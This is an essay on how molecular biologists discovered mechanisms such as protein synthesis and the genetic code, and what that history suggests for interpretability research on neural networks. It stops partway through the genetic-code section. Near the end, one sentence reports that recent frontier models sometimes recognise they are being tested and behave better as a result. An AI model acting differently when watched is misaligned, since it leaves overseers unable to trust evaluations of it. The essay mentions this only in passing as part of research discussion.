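# How molecular biologists found mechanisms, and what that suggests for interpretability research

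## Background: mechanisms in cells and in neural networks

Molecular biology is the study of the large molecules in living things, especially those that store and use hereditary information. Between about 1940 and 1966, molecular biologists worked out how cells copy genes and use them to make proteins. Interpretability is research into how a trained neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, computes its outputs. Interpretability researchers often compare their work to biology, and they disagree about which problems and methods deserve effort. Molecular biologists faced similar choices, and we now know which of those choices led to discoveries.

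### How a cell makes a protein

Proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds and so what the protein can do. To make a protein, a cell therefore needs both energy to form the strong bonds between amino acids and a way to put the amino acids in the right order.

The order comes from DNA. A DNA molecule has two long strands wound round each other, and each strand is a string of chemical bases of four kinds, written A, T, C and G. An A on one strand sits opposite a T on the other, and a C opposite a G, so the sequence of either strand determines the sequence of the other. Weak attractions called hydrogen bonds, which form between the paired bases, hold the strands together. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed this double helix in 1953, relying heavily on X-ray data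 from Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005) records that they used Franklin's data without her permission or knowledge.

A gene is a stretch of DNA whose sequence specifies, in the simplest case, one protein. The cell reads the sequence three bases at a time. DNA has four bases, so there are 64 possible triplets, called codons, and each codon specifies either one amino acid or the end of the protein. CAC, for example, specifies histidine. Because the code covers only 20 amino acids, most of them have more than one codon.

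RNA is the intermediate between DNA and protein. It is a close chemical relative of DNA, but it usually has a single strand and has the base U where DNA has T. By 1966 biologists described the process as follows. An enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) moves along the gene and builds a strand of RNA by matching new bases to one of the DNA strands. Where that strand has GTG, the RNA gets CAC. In animals and plants, this copy, called messenger RNA, leaves the nucleus, where the DNA stays, and attaches to a ribosome, a large particle made of protein and its own RNA. Meanwhile, other enzymes use energy from ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, to attach each amino acid to a small molecule called transfer RNA. The transfer RNA that carries the amino acid histidine has three exposed bases, GUG, which pair with the CAC on the messenger RNA. The ribosome holds two neighbouring transfer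 RNAs in position while their amino acids bond, then moves three bases along the messenger RNA and takes in the next transfer RNA. When it reaches a stop codon, it releases the finished chain.

The ribosome makes whatever protein the messenger RNA specifies, which biologists did not realise for most of the 1950s. RNA has three roles in making proteins, as messenger, as carrier of amino acids and as part of the ribosome. Most of the RNA in a cell is in the ribosomes.

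Textbooks shorten all this to DNA → RNA → protein. Crick's "central dogma" of 1958 is the narrower claim that sequence information can pass from DNA or RNA into protein but cannot get back out. In the late 1970s, biologists found that non-coding stretches split many genes into pieces, but the steps above still hold.

### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science have tried to say what makes such an account an explanation. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to a finish. In other words, a mechanism's parts and their activities are organised so that they regularly produce a given outcome from a given starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most cited definitions.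 It adds that philosophers in this tradition generally try to capture how scientists use the word and avoid strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

The activities matter as much as the parts. Machamer and colleagues point out that pneumonia is cured by something penicillin does, not by penicillin as such. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation lies in the arrows. In a complete description, every stage from start to finish produces the next by an activity that the field understands. Where nobody can name the activity, an arrow is missing, and the description is a "sketch" that shows where work remains.

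Two diagrams of protein synthesis from the 1950s show the difference between leaving a step out of a mechanism and including a wrong one. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew protein synthesis as a flow of energy, in which ATP activates the amino acids and they then join up in particles that were later found to contain ribosomes. His diagram was correct as far as it went, but it had no step that put the amino acids in order. Watson's diagram of February 1954 included one. Adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, Watson supposed that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it, but RNA has no such holes.

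So an account of a mechanism can be complete from start to finish and still be false. Machamer and colleagues accept this, writing that the holes made protein synthesis intelligible without being correct. To find out whether a proposed mechanism is the real one, an experimenter has to intervene on it, for instance by altering one part and checking whether the outcome changes as predicted.

In their view, a description of a mechanism has to go down as far as whatever the field treats as basic. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and the bonds between them, and rarely see a need to go on to quantum physics.

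### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. It takes an image or text encoded as numbers and passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple rule to each sum. One common rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is a unit that computes one such sum, and its activation is the number it takes on for a given input. A training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data. The developers can read every weight in the finished network and still not know how it produces its outputs.

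*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the study of how a neural network works into three steps: taking the network apart into components, describing what each component does, and testing the description. Researchers call this reverse engineering when they hope to do it for all or nearly all of what a network has learned.

Most of them look for components called features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that some neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, respond to curves at a particular angle. They checked this in seven ways. In the most demanding, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of how the network detects curves, and the result behaved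 much like the original. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects a car from windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

Many neurons stand for more than one feature, which makes the first of the three steps harder. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that these have in common. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits very hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

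Neurons with more than one meaning seem to be the norm in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports an attempt to explain neurons automatically, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. The explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. GPT-4's limitations may account for some of the failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with a single meaning also exist, sometimes in the same layer as the others.

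### Three features in two neurons

Polysemantic neurons are an observation. Superposition is a hypothesis that would explain them: a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features, red, green and blue. Give each feature a direction, that is, a fixed pair of activations:

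- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

These pairs can be drawn as three arrows from a common centre, 120 degrees apart. When several features are present, their pairs are added together. Both neurons are now polysemantic. Red pushes the first neuron up while green and blue push it down, and green and blue push the second in opposite directions.

A later layer can test for a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adding the two products, and applying ReLU.

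| Features present | Activations | Sums for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the later layer recovers it exactly. With two, it recovers the right features at half their strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, so white and black have the same representation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) are both encoded as (0.33, 0). The scheme works only if no more than two features are present at once.

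This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few of the possible features are present in any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed small networks learning superposition during training. One network had five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

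Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The number that can be active at once is more limited. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, if features are either on or off and their directions are well spread, a layer of *d* neurons can handle every combination of active features up to a number that grows as the square root of *d*. If the combinations are random and a small chance of error is acceptable, that number can grow almost in proportion to *d*. Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for overlapping directions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute how well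 the hypothesis describes them.

If superposition is roughly right, the features are present in the activations, and researchers can try to recover them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In the colour example, it would rewrite (0.5, 0.87) as a combination of red and green only. Researchers don't specify the colours in advance. The SAE learns the three directions from many examples of activations, through training that favours rebuilding each example accurately and using few features. The method assumes that features are directions and that they are sparse. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) points out that SAE results still need checking by resource-intensive causal experiments.

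### A circuit by the biologists' standard

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the circuit they traced, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour the word "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

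That looks much like a mechanism, with a starting point, an outcome, and arrows that researchers have tested by changing a part. It also has gaps. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin runs alongside the two-step route. The tool leaves a remainder in each trace that nobody can interpret, and it does not explain the model's attention layers, which move information from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues say that such diagrams simplify the model, and that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In Machamer and colleagues' vocabulary, the Dallas circuit is a sketch, though Lindsey and colleagues do not use that vocabulary for their own work.

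Some interpretability researchers want a standard as strict as the philosophers'. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", ranging from any research on a model's internals to research that identifies causes. The strictest version they discuss requires a complete causal path from input to output, which is nearly the same as the no-gaps rule. They note that it would exclude most of the field's early work, and few researchers have adopted it.

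### Where the comparison with biology comes from

*Zoom In*, an essay written mainly by Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", did much to start the comparison between cells and neural networks. It proposed that a new science often begins when an instrument lets people look at something familiar in finer detail, as the microscope did with cells, and that neural networks might be ready for similarly close study. Olah and colleagues modeled their three claims on those Theodor Schwann published about cells in 1839, of which two survive in modern biology and the third was badly wrong. They claimed that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim, but they recognized how much depended on it, and asked whether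 anyone would study cells in general if every species had completely different ones.

Five years later, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (Lindsey et al.) gave another reason for the comparison with biology, which is that evolution and training are both simple processes that produce intricate results. The paper compared features to cells but warned readers not to take this too literally, because features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined.

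Both works rely mainly on the example of the microscope and the cell. *Zoom In* mentions X-ray crystallography and DNA in only one sentence. The experiments that explained protein synthesis are a different kind of precedent because hardly any of them involved seeing something for the first time, so comparing them to interpretability needs a separate argument.

### What a historical lesson can be

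Lindley Darden, one of the three philosophers behind the definition of mechanism, draws strategies for scientists from past cases in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (2002) and calls them "compiled hindsight". Darden offers them as advice, claiming only that the scientists in those cases could have used them and that others in a similar position might find them useful, not that the scientists consciously followed them or that anyone else must. One failure does not refute such a strategy, because good advice does not always work, and one success does little to establish it. A strategy is more useful with an explanation of why it worked where it did, because a reader can then ask whether the same conditions hold elsewhere.

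Darden also gives a reason to be modest about borrowing from distant fields. Crick later compared the ribosome moving along the messenger to the reading head of a tape recorder. The comparison is good, but Darden knows of no evidence that it helped anyone discover what ribosomes do. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar, whose work Darden cites, studied molecular biology laboratories and found that scientists drew analogies from their own and neighbouring fields in their research, and reserved more distant ones for emphasizing a point or teaching new staff.

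## Choosing a simple organism: bacterial viruses and E. coli

In the 1930s geneticists could tell roughly where on a chromosome a gene lay, but not what it was made of or how it copied itself. Much of what they knew came from fruit flies, which take about ten days per generation. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations in flies, wrote in 1936 that the geneticist was "helpless" to go further alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Muller then asked physicists and chemists to volunteer.

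Max Delbrück, a German physicist, and Salvador Luria, an Italian trained in medicine, were among those who took up the problem. Both chose to study bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage is little more than DNA inside a protein coat, but it reproduces and passes on its traits, so it must contain genes, and it has very little else to complicate the study of them. Luria came to phages partly by luck. According to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, he started talking on a stalled trolley car with a microbiologist who was using phages to measure bacteria in the Tiber.

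### Speed and numbers

Phages multiply very fast. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, describes the puzzle that occupied Delbrück, Luria and their colleagues, who became known as the phage group. One particle infects a bacterium, and half an hour later some 200 come out. If every new particle infected another bacterium, there would be 40,000 after an hour and 1.6 billion after two.

Phages are also easy to count. An experimenter dilutes a sample, mixes it with bacteria and spreads the mixture on a dish. The bacteria grow into a cloudy layer, with a clear spot wherever a phage landed and its descendants killed the surrounding bacteria. Multiplying the number of spots by the dilution factor gives the number of live phages in the sample. The phage group thus had a cheap and reliable assay, a repeatable measurement of the process they wanted to study.

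In 1943 Luria and Delbrück used large numbers of bacteria to find out how they become resistant to phages. When phages attack a dish of bacteria, a few bacteria survive, and their descendants are resistant too. If contact with the phage causes this resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, and cultures of the same size should have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If the survivors mutated before they met a phage, their number depends on when the mutation happened. A mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant bacterium, while a mutation ten generations earlier leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Most cultures should then have few survivors, and an occasional one should have a great many.

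In one of Luria and Delbrück's experiments, 20 separately grown cultures had an average of 11 survivors, but 11 of the cultures had none and one had 107. Ten samples from a single culture, which served as a check on the counting, had between 13 and 26. The much larger variation between separate cultures showed that the mutations had occurred before the bacteria were exposed to the virus. Luria and Delbrück learned this about bacterial genes without looking inside a bacterium, and they could not have done it with an organism that takes ten days to breed.

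### The phage treaty

Until 1944 most researchers worked on phages and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories disagreed, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or they had studied different viruses. Delbrück therefore negotiated an agreement among researchers, later called the phage treaty, to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

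Delbrück also recruited researchers through a phage course, held every summer from 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers. Hayes counts well over 400 students across 26 years. Of the about 130 people who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

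Results from different laboratories then began to build on each other. T2, T4 and T6 are so closely related that researchers treated them as a single entity when discussing their findings, according to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*. Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar later built a large collection of T4 mutants and shared it freely.

The treaty had a drawback, because all seven phages kill the bacteria they infect, while some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for many generations. Delbrück doubted that this happened until André Lwoff demonstrated it in Paris around 1950 by watching single bacteria. The narrow choice still causes problems for researchers who want to use phages in medicine. *Completing the BASEL phage collection to unlock hidden diversity* calls the small number and diversity of the model phages "a severe limitation"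 for this work. But Delbrück was looking for something that all phages share, so a few well-studied ones were enough for his purpose.

### The new physics that never came

Delbrück had another reason for wanting to study the simplest thing that reproduces. The Nobel Prize organisation's biography, *Max Delbrück*, traces his interest in biology to the physicist Niels Bohr's idea of complementarity. In quantum physics, an experiment that fixes an electron's position rules out one that fixes its momentum, yet physicists need both descriptions. Bohr wondered whether life was similar, since tracking every atom in a cell would kill it. Delbrück hoped that studying reproduction in a simple enough system would lead ordinary physics into a paradox, and that the paradox would point to a new principle.

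No paradox appeared, because cells copy genes by ordinary chemistry, using hydrogen bonds to match the bases. The phage geneticist Gunther Stent later described this as the whole answer to the mystery of heredity, at a meeting about Delbrück reported by LabLit, a magazine about laboratory life.

The mistake did little harm, probably because an organism simple enough to expose a paradox was also simple enough to solve if there was none. Delbrück was less fortunate in the 1950s, when he turned to perception and picked a light-sensitive fungus as the simple case. Robinson judges in *Delbrück, Max* that the fungus had too little in common with animals for the research to be strongly relevant to them. Both times Delbrück chose the simplest organism that showed the behaviour, but only the phage shared its mechanism with the organisms that biologists ultimately wanted to explain.

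### Avery's chemistry

The first strong case that genes are DNA came from work on pneumococci, the bacteria that cause pneumonia, rather than from the phage group. In 1928 Frederick Griffith had found that harmless pneumococci could turn deadly when mixed with dead bacteria of a deadly strain. Something passed from the dead cells to the living ones, and their descendants inherited it. Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, set out to identify it. They made an extract of the deadly strain and removed the protein, fats, carbohydrates and RNA, and what remained could still transform harmless bacteria. *Understanding biochemistry* describes the complementary test, in which an enzyme that breaks down DNA stopped the extract from working. They published in February 1944, and Greenspan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, praises the study's "extraordinary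 rigor".

Some biologists accepted the result at once, but not all. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, gives several reasons for the scepticism. DNA looked too monotonous to carry instructions, because it has only four bases and chemists thought they probably occurred in equal amounts, whereas proteins were known to be enormously varied. In 1936 Wendell Stanley had wrongly reported that the active part of another simple virus, which infects tobacco, was protein, and he received a Nobel Prize for this work in 1946. Few people knew about transformation in pneumococci, and attempts to show it in other species convinced few. Alfred Mirsky, a colleague of Avery's at Rockefeller, argued that minute traces of protein in the extract might be causing the transformation. Further purification is unlikely to settle that objection, since a critic can always suppose that a smaller trace remains.

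### The blender experiment

Alfred Hershey, a member of the phage group, and Martha Chase labelled the two parts of phage T2 and tracked where each went, rather than trying to purify DNA.

*Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage* (Hershey and Chase, 1952) first establishes how the phage particle is built. DNA contains phosphorus but no sulphur, and protein contains sulphur but hardly any phosphorus. Hershey and Chase therefore grew some phages in bacteria fed with radioactive sulphur, to label the protein, and others in bacteria fed with radioactive phosphorus, to label the DNA. They burst the phages by putting them in strong salt solution and suddenly diluting it. Nearly all the sulphur was in the empty coats, which still stuck to bacteria, while nearly all the DNA floated free and did not stick. So the protein coat protects the DNA and attaches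 the phage to the bacterium.

They then let labelled phages attach to fresh bacteria for a few minutes, spun the mixture in a centrifuge to remove unattached phages, and put the bacteria in a kitchen blender, which tore off whatever was clinging to the outside. They spun the mixture again to separate the bacteria from the debris and measured the radioactivity in each. They also let infected bacteria produce new phages and measured how much of the parents' label these had inherited.

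| | Sulphur (protein) | Phosphorus (DNA) |
|---|---|---|
| Torn off by the blender | 75% | 15% |
| Still with the bacteria | 25% | 85% |
| Inherited by the new phages | under 1% | 30% or more |

The bacteria could still produce phages after the blender had removed three quarters of the phage protein. So the protein coat's function is mostly complete once it has attached. Most of the phage DNA had entered the bacteria, and a good part of it appeared in the next generation of phages.

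However, a quarter of the sulphur stayed with the bacteria, which is far more protein than the traces Mirsky complained about in Avery's extract. The offspring figure suggests that most of this was coat that the blender failed to remove. But a little protein could still have entered the cell, done something essential and not been passed on. Hershey and Chase wrote that the protein probably has no function once the phage is growing inside the cell, that "the DNA has some function", and that nobody should draw further chemical conclusions from the data. In 1953, after the double helix, Hershey still argued in public that DNA was probably not the only thing that determines heredity.

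Cobb thinks many textbooks get both the data and the history wrong when they treat the question as closed in 1952. Macmillan's *Data Analysis Problem*, a student exercise, credits the blender experiment with removing any remaining doubt, but Cobb mentions an article in *Nature* that still allowed for protein genes in 1961. He argues that the experiment persuaded people largely because Avery had gone first, and that data of that quality would not have convinced anyone otherwise. Hershey had followed Avery's work closely, and in 1950 and 1951 other members of the phage group were already wondering whether a phage works like a hypodermic syringe.

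Other evidence also suggested that genes were made of DNA. Daniel Mazia argued in 1950 that genetic material should be present in equal amounts in all ordinary cells of a species and in half that amount in eggs and sperm. DNA fit this pattern, and no known protein did. The double helix then suggested how DNA could be copied and how its sequence could carry information.

The two experiments also had different weaknesses. Protein might have contaminated Avery's extract, and viral coats might have clung to Hershey and Chase's bacteria, but it would take a coincidence for unrelated errors to point to the same molecule. The choice of organism probably helped too, although Cobb does not make this argument. Dozens of people had worked with T2 on the same strain of bacteria and knew how it behaved, while very few had worked with pneumococcal transformation. Later experiments have upheld the conclusion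 many times. Virology Blog's *From a food blender to real-time fluorescent imaging* describes one that did so using real-time fluorescence.

### From E. coli to the elephant

The French biologist Jacques Monod is usually credited with the bold claim that what is true for *E. coli*, a bacterium a few thousandths of a millimetre long, is true for the elephant.

It was right for the genetic code. The same codons stand for the same amino acids in bacteria and elephants, with a few exceptions elsewhere. Crick later argued that changing the meaning of one codon would alter nearly all of a cell's proteins at once and almost certainly kill it. Once the common ancestor of living things had the code, its descendants could hardly change it.

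The saying was wrong about the layout of genes. In *E. coli*, the sequence of a gene matches the sequence of its protein from one end to the other, and biologists expected the same everywhere. In 1977 two groups, led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, studied an adenovirus, which infects human cells. They let its messenger RNA pair with its DNA and looked at them under an electron microscope. The RNA matched several separate stretches of DNA, and the DNA between them stuck out in loops. Human cells copy the whole gene into RNA, cut out the non-coding pieces (introns) and join the rest. A year later biologists found that a cell can join the pieces in more than one way, and so make several proteins from one gene.

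Further work on the protein-coding genes of *E. coli* probably would not have revealed interrupted genes. Yet Sharp and Roberts found them with a method close to Delbrück's. They too chose a small virus because its host was too complicated, but the host of their virus had interrupted genes of its own. Even T4 has interrupted genes, but researchers didn't find the first one until 1984, after forty years of work on that phage and seven years after Sharp and Roberts's discovery.

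In 1961 François Jacob and Monod explained how *E. coli* regulates the genes for digesting lactose. A protein called a repressor sits on the DNA and blocks the genes, and it comes off when lactose is available. This is negative control, in which genes are on unless something blocks them. After this result, many biologists came to believe that all gene control worked that way.

Ellis Englesberg studied the genes for another sugar, arabinose, and found that they did not fit the repressor model. If a regulatory gene makes a repressor, a mutant without that gene should produce the enzymes all the time. Englesberg's mutants without the regulatory gene, *araC*, produced hardly any, even with plenty of arabinose. In the mid-1960s he concluded that *araC* makes a protein that switches the genes on. Sceptics suggested that the protein might instead disable a repressor that nobody had found, in which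 case control would still be negative. Biologists generally accepted positive control only after experiments around 1971 showed that the *araC* protein turned the genes on in cell-free extracts. By then they also knew that the lactose genes need an activating protein to run at full strength.

People usually cite Monod's saying to warn that animals differ from bacteria, but Englesberg was also working on *E. coli*. Biologists had generalised from one set of genes to the neighbouring ones in the same cell. Researchers can go wrong even when they study only one model organism, if they assume that every mechanism must work like the first one they understood.

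### Which network to study

Interpretability researchers also have to choose which system to study, and they have more freedom than biologists because they can build it themselves. At one extreme are toy models, such as the tiny networks in which Elhage and colleagues studied superposition. The researchers decide what features the data contain, so they know the right answer and can check whether a method finds it. At the other extreme are frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time. These have the behaviour that worries people, but outsiders usually cannot get the weights, and developers replace the models within months.

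GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, falls between them. It is the field's closest equivalent to T4. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop, and so many groups have studied it that they can check each other's work. But nobody designed it to be understood, and its neurons are mostly polysemantic.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get round that problem by training small language models whose wiring is easier to follow. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept across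 many neurons.

To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task on its own. They froze everything else at its average activation, so it carried no information about the particular input. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predict text equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

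One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer computes two numbers for each word or symbol. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the output. The diagram shows the whole circuit, which has nine connections. This circuit comes closer than the Dallas circuit to meeting Machamer, Darden and Craver's standard for a complete mechanism.

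The circuit for closing brackets is less tidy but more revealing. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets, and a simple list ends with one. The model has a signal that marks each opening bracket. An attention head averages that signal over all the text so far, and a second head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. But the average depends on the length of the text, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 symbols and 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. They also got it to close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

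They then gave long nested lists to dense models of similar ability, which they had not used to find the circuit. Those models made the same mistake.

Weight-sparse models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to reach the frontier. The team chose three circuits to examine by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one by one, and that this is not true of dense models such as Pythia-70m. Sparse models are therefore better to study, but they differ from ordinary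 networks in the same property that makes them so.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Whether a finding from one network applies to others depends on universality, the claim in *Zoom In* that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Living things share a genetic code because they share an ancestor. Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so any similarity between them must come from similar data, design or training.

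There is some good evidence that different neural networks learn similar components. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks, although image networks have been a poor guide to how readable neurons are in language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), found the same kind of attention head in language models of widely varying sizes. When a word recurs, an induction head finds its earlier occurrence and copies what followed it. The evidence that these heads are important is strongest for the small models, where the researchers could observe the effect of removing them.

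Other results are less encouraging. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons responded to the same inputs across models. Superposition could account for part of this, since two networks might store the same feature in different combinations of neurons. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda avoided that difficulty in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) by training very small networks on a mathematical task with a known structure. All the networks used solutions from one family, but they varied from run to run in which members of the family they learned and in what order.

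Gao and colleagues suggest that sparse and dense models of every size may share universal "circuit motifs". They have a little evidence for this besides the bracket experiment. Sparse and dense models are bad at predicting largely the same words, though two systems can have difficulty with the same problem and still solve it differently. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they edited the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. But the training had pushed the two models to correspond, so these results do not show that the models would have developed the same mechanism independently.

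Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal in 2025, is wary of studying toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and specially constructed model organisms in place of frontier models. It argued that these substitutes are so artificial, and so different from frontier models, that a researcher can easily end up studying "weird quirks" that do not generalise. The team did not rule such work out, but it asked for a stronger case in advance that the work bears on a goal that matters, and a task that would show progress towards that goal.

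The history of biology gives this worry some support. Delbrück's fungus was a simple system, but studying it produced little, and work on E. coli, the organism biologists knew best, did not reveal split genes. The bracket experiment addresses the worry most directly. Gao and colleagues found a mechanism in a network trained to be sparse, used it to predict an unexpected failure on long lists, and confirmed that failure in ordinary dense networks. If the mechanism had been a quirk of sparse training, the dense networks should have handled long lists. Researchers can therefore test whether each mechanism generalises without first settling whether universality is true.

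The reply has a limit, because those dense models were small too. The experiment doesn't show that a frontier model counts brackets by taking an average, and a frontier model that did so would be poor at programming. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of legible models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Such a series would at least show whether the same motifs persist as models grow.

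Researchers cannot use a small network to find the mechanism behind a behaviour it lacks. Recent frontier models, for example, sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result, but GPT-2 Small does not. For behaviours that small networks do have, such as copying a name or closing a bracket, the phage group's example favours starting with a small network and sharing it widely. Englesberg's experience suggests testing a result on a second network, and on a second task in the first network, before treating it as a rule.

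## The attempt to deduce the genetic code by theory, 1953 to 1961

The double helix suggested that the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein, but not how. Single bases could specify only 4 amino acids and pairs only 16, too few for the 20 found in proteins, while the 64 triplets seemed far too many. For the next eight years a small group of physicists, chemists and biologists tried to deduce the rule with very little data. *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015) lists 16 schemes that they called codes between 1953 and 1958, none of which cells use.

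### Gamow's diamonds

George Gamow, a cosmologist with no experience in biology, read Watson and Crick's paper in June 1953 and sent *Nature* a scheme for the genetic code in October. He proposed that proteins form directly on DNA, where each amino acid would fit into a matching diamond-shaped hollow between the bases. Watson soon adapted the idea to RNA.

Roth, in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, shows how this gives 20 kinds of hollow. Each diamond has a base at each of its four corners. The left and right corners belong to the same base pair, so either one determines the other. The top and bottom bases come from the pairs above and below and can be anything. Three bases therefore describe a diamond, and there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 diamonds. Gamow then assumed that turning a diamond over makes no difference to the amino acid:

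- If left and right can change places, only two kinds of central pair remain, A with T and G with C.
- If top and bottom can change places, they have 10 combinations, 4 with the same base twice and 6 with two different bases.

Two times ten is 20.

The diamonds overlap, however. If bases 1, 2 and 3 define one diamond, bases 2, 3 and 4 define the next, and only base 4 is free to vary. Only four triplets can follow any given triplet, and only four can precede it, so each amino acid limits which ones can be next to it.

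Crick refuted the diamond code by showing that it ruled out sequences found in real proteins. In the class of diamond that Roth works through, only one amino acid can stand on both sides of a given amino acid, yet biochemists had found tyrosine between two serines and also between two leucines. Sheep insulin also differs from the insulin of another mammal in a single amino acid, but in an overlapping code, changing one base would normally change two or three neighbouring amino acids. The diamond code also had no direction, so the same DNA would specify a protein and its reverse. Watson objected that cells make proteins outside the nucleus, and Gamow later switched to RNA.

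### Brenner's count

Gamow founded the RNA Tie Club to spread ideas about the code. It had 20 members, one for each amino acid, and four honorary places, one for each base. The club never held an official meeting, but its members sent one another notes that were too speculative for a journal. In one of these notes, in early 1955, Crick criticized the diamond code. He also suggested that a small adaptor molecule brings each amino acid to its place, which was later confirmed.

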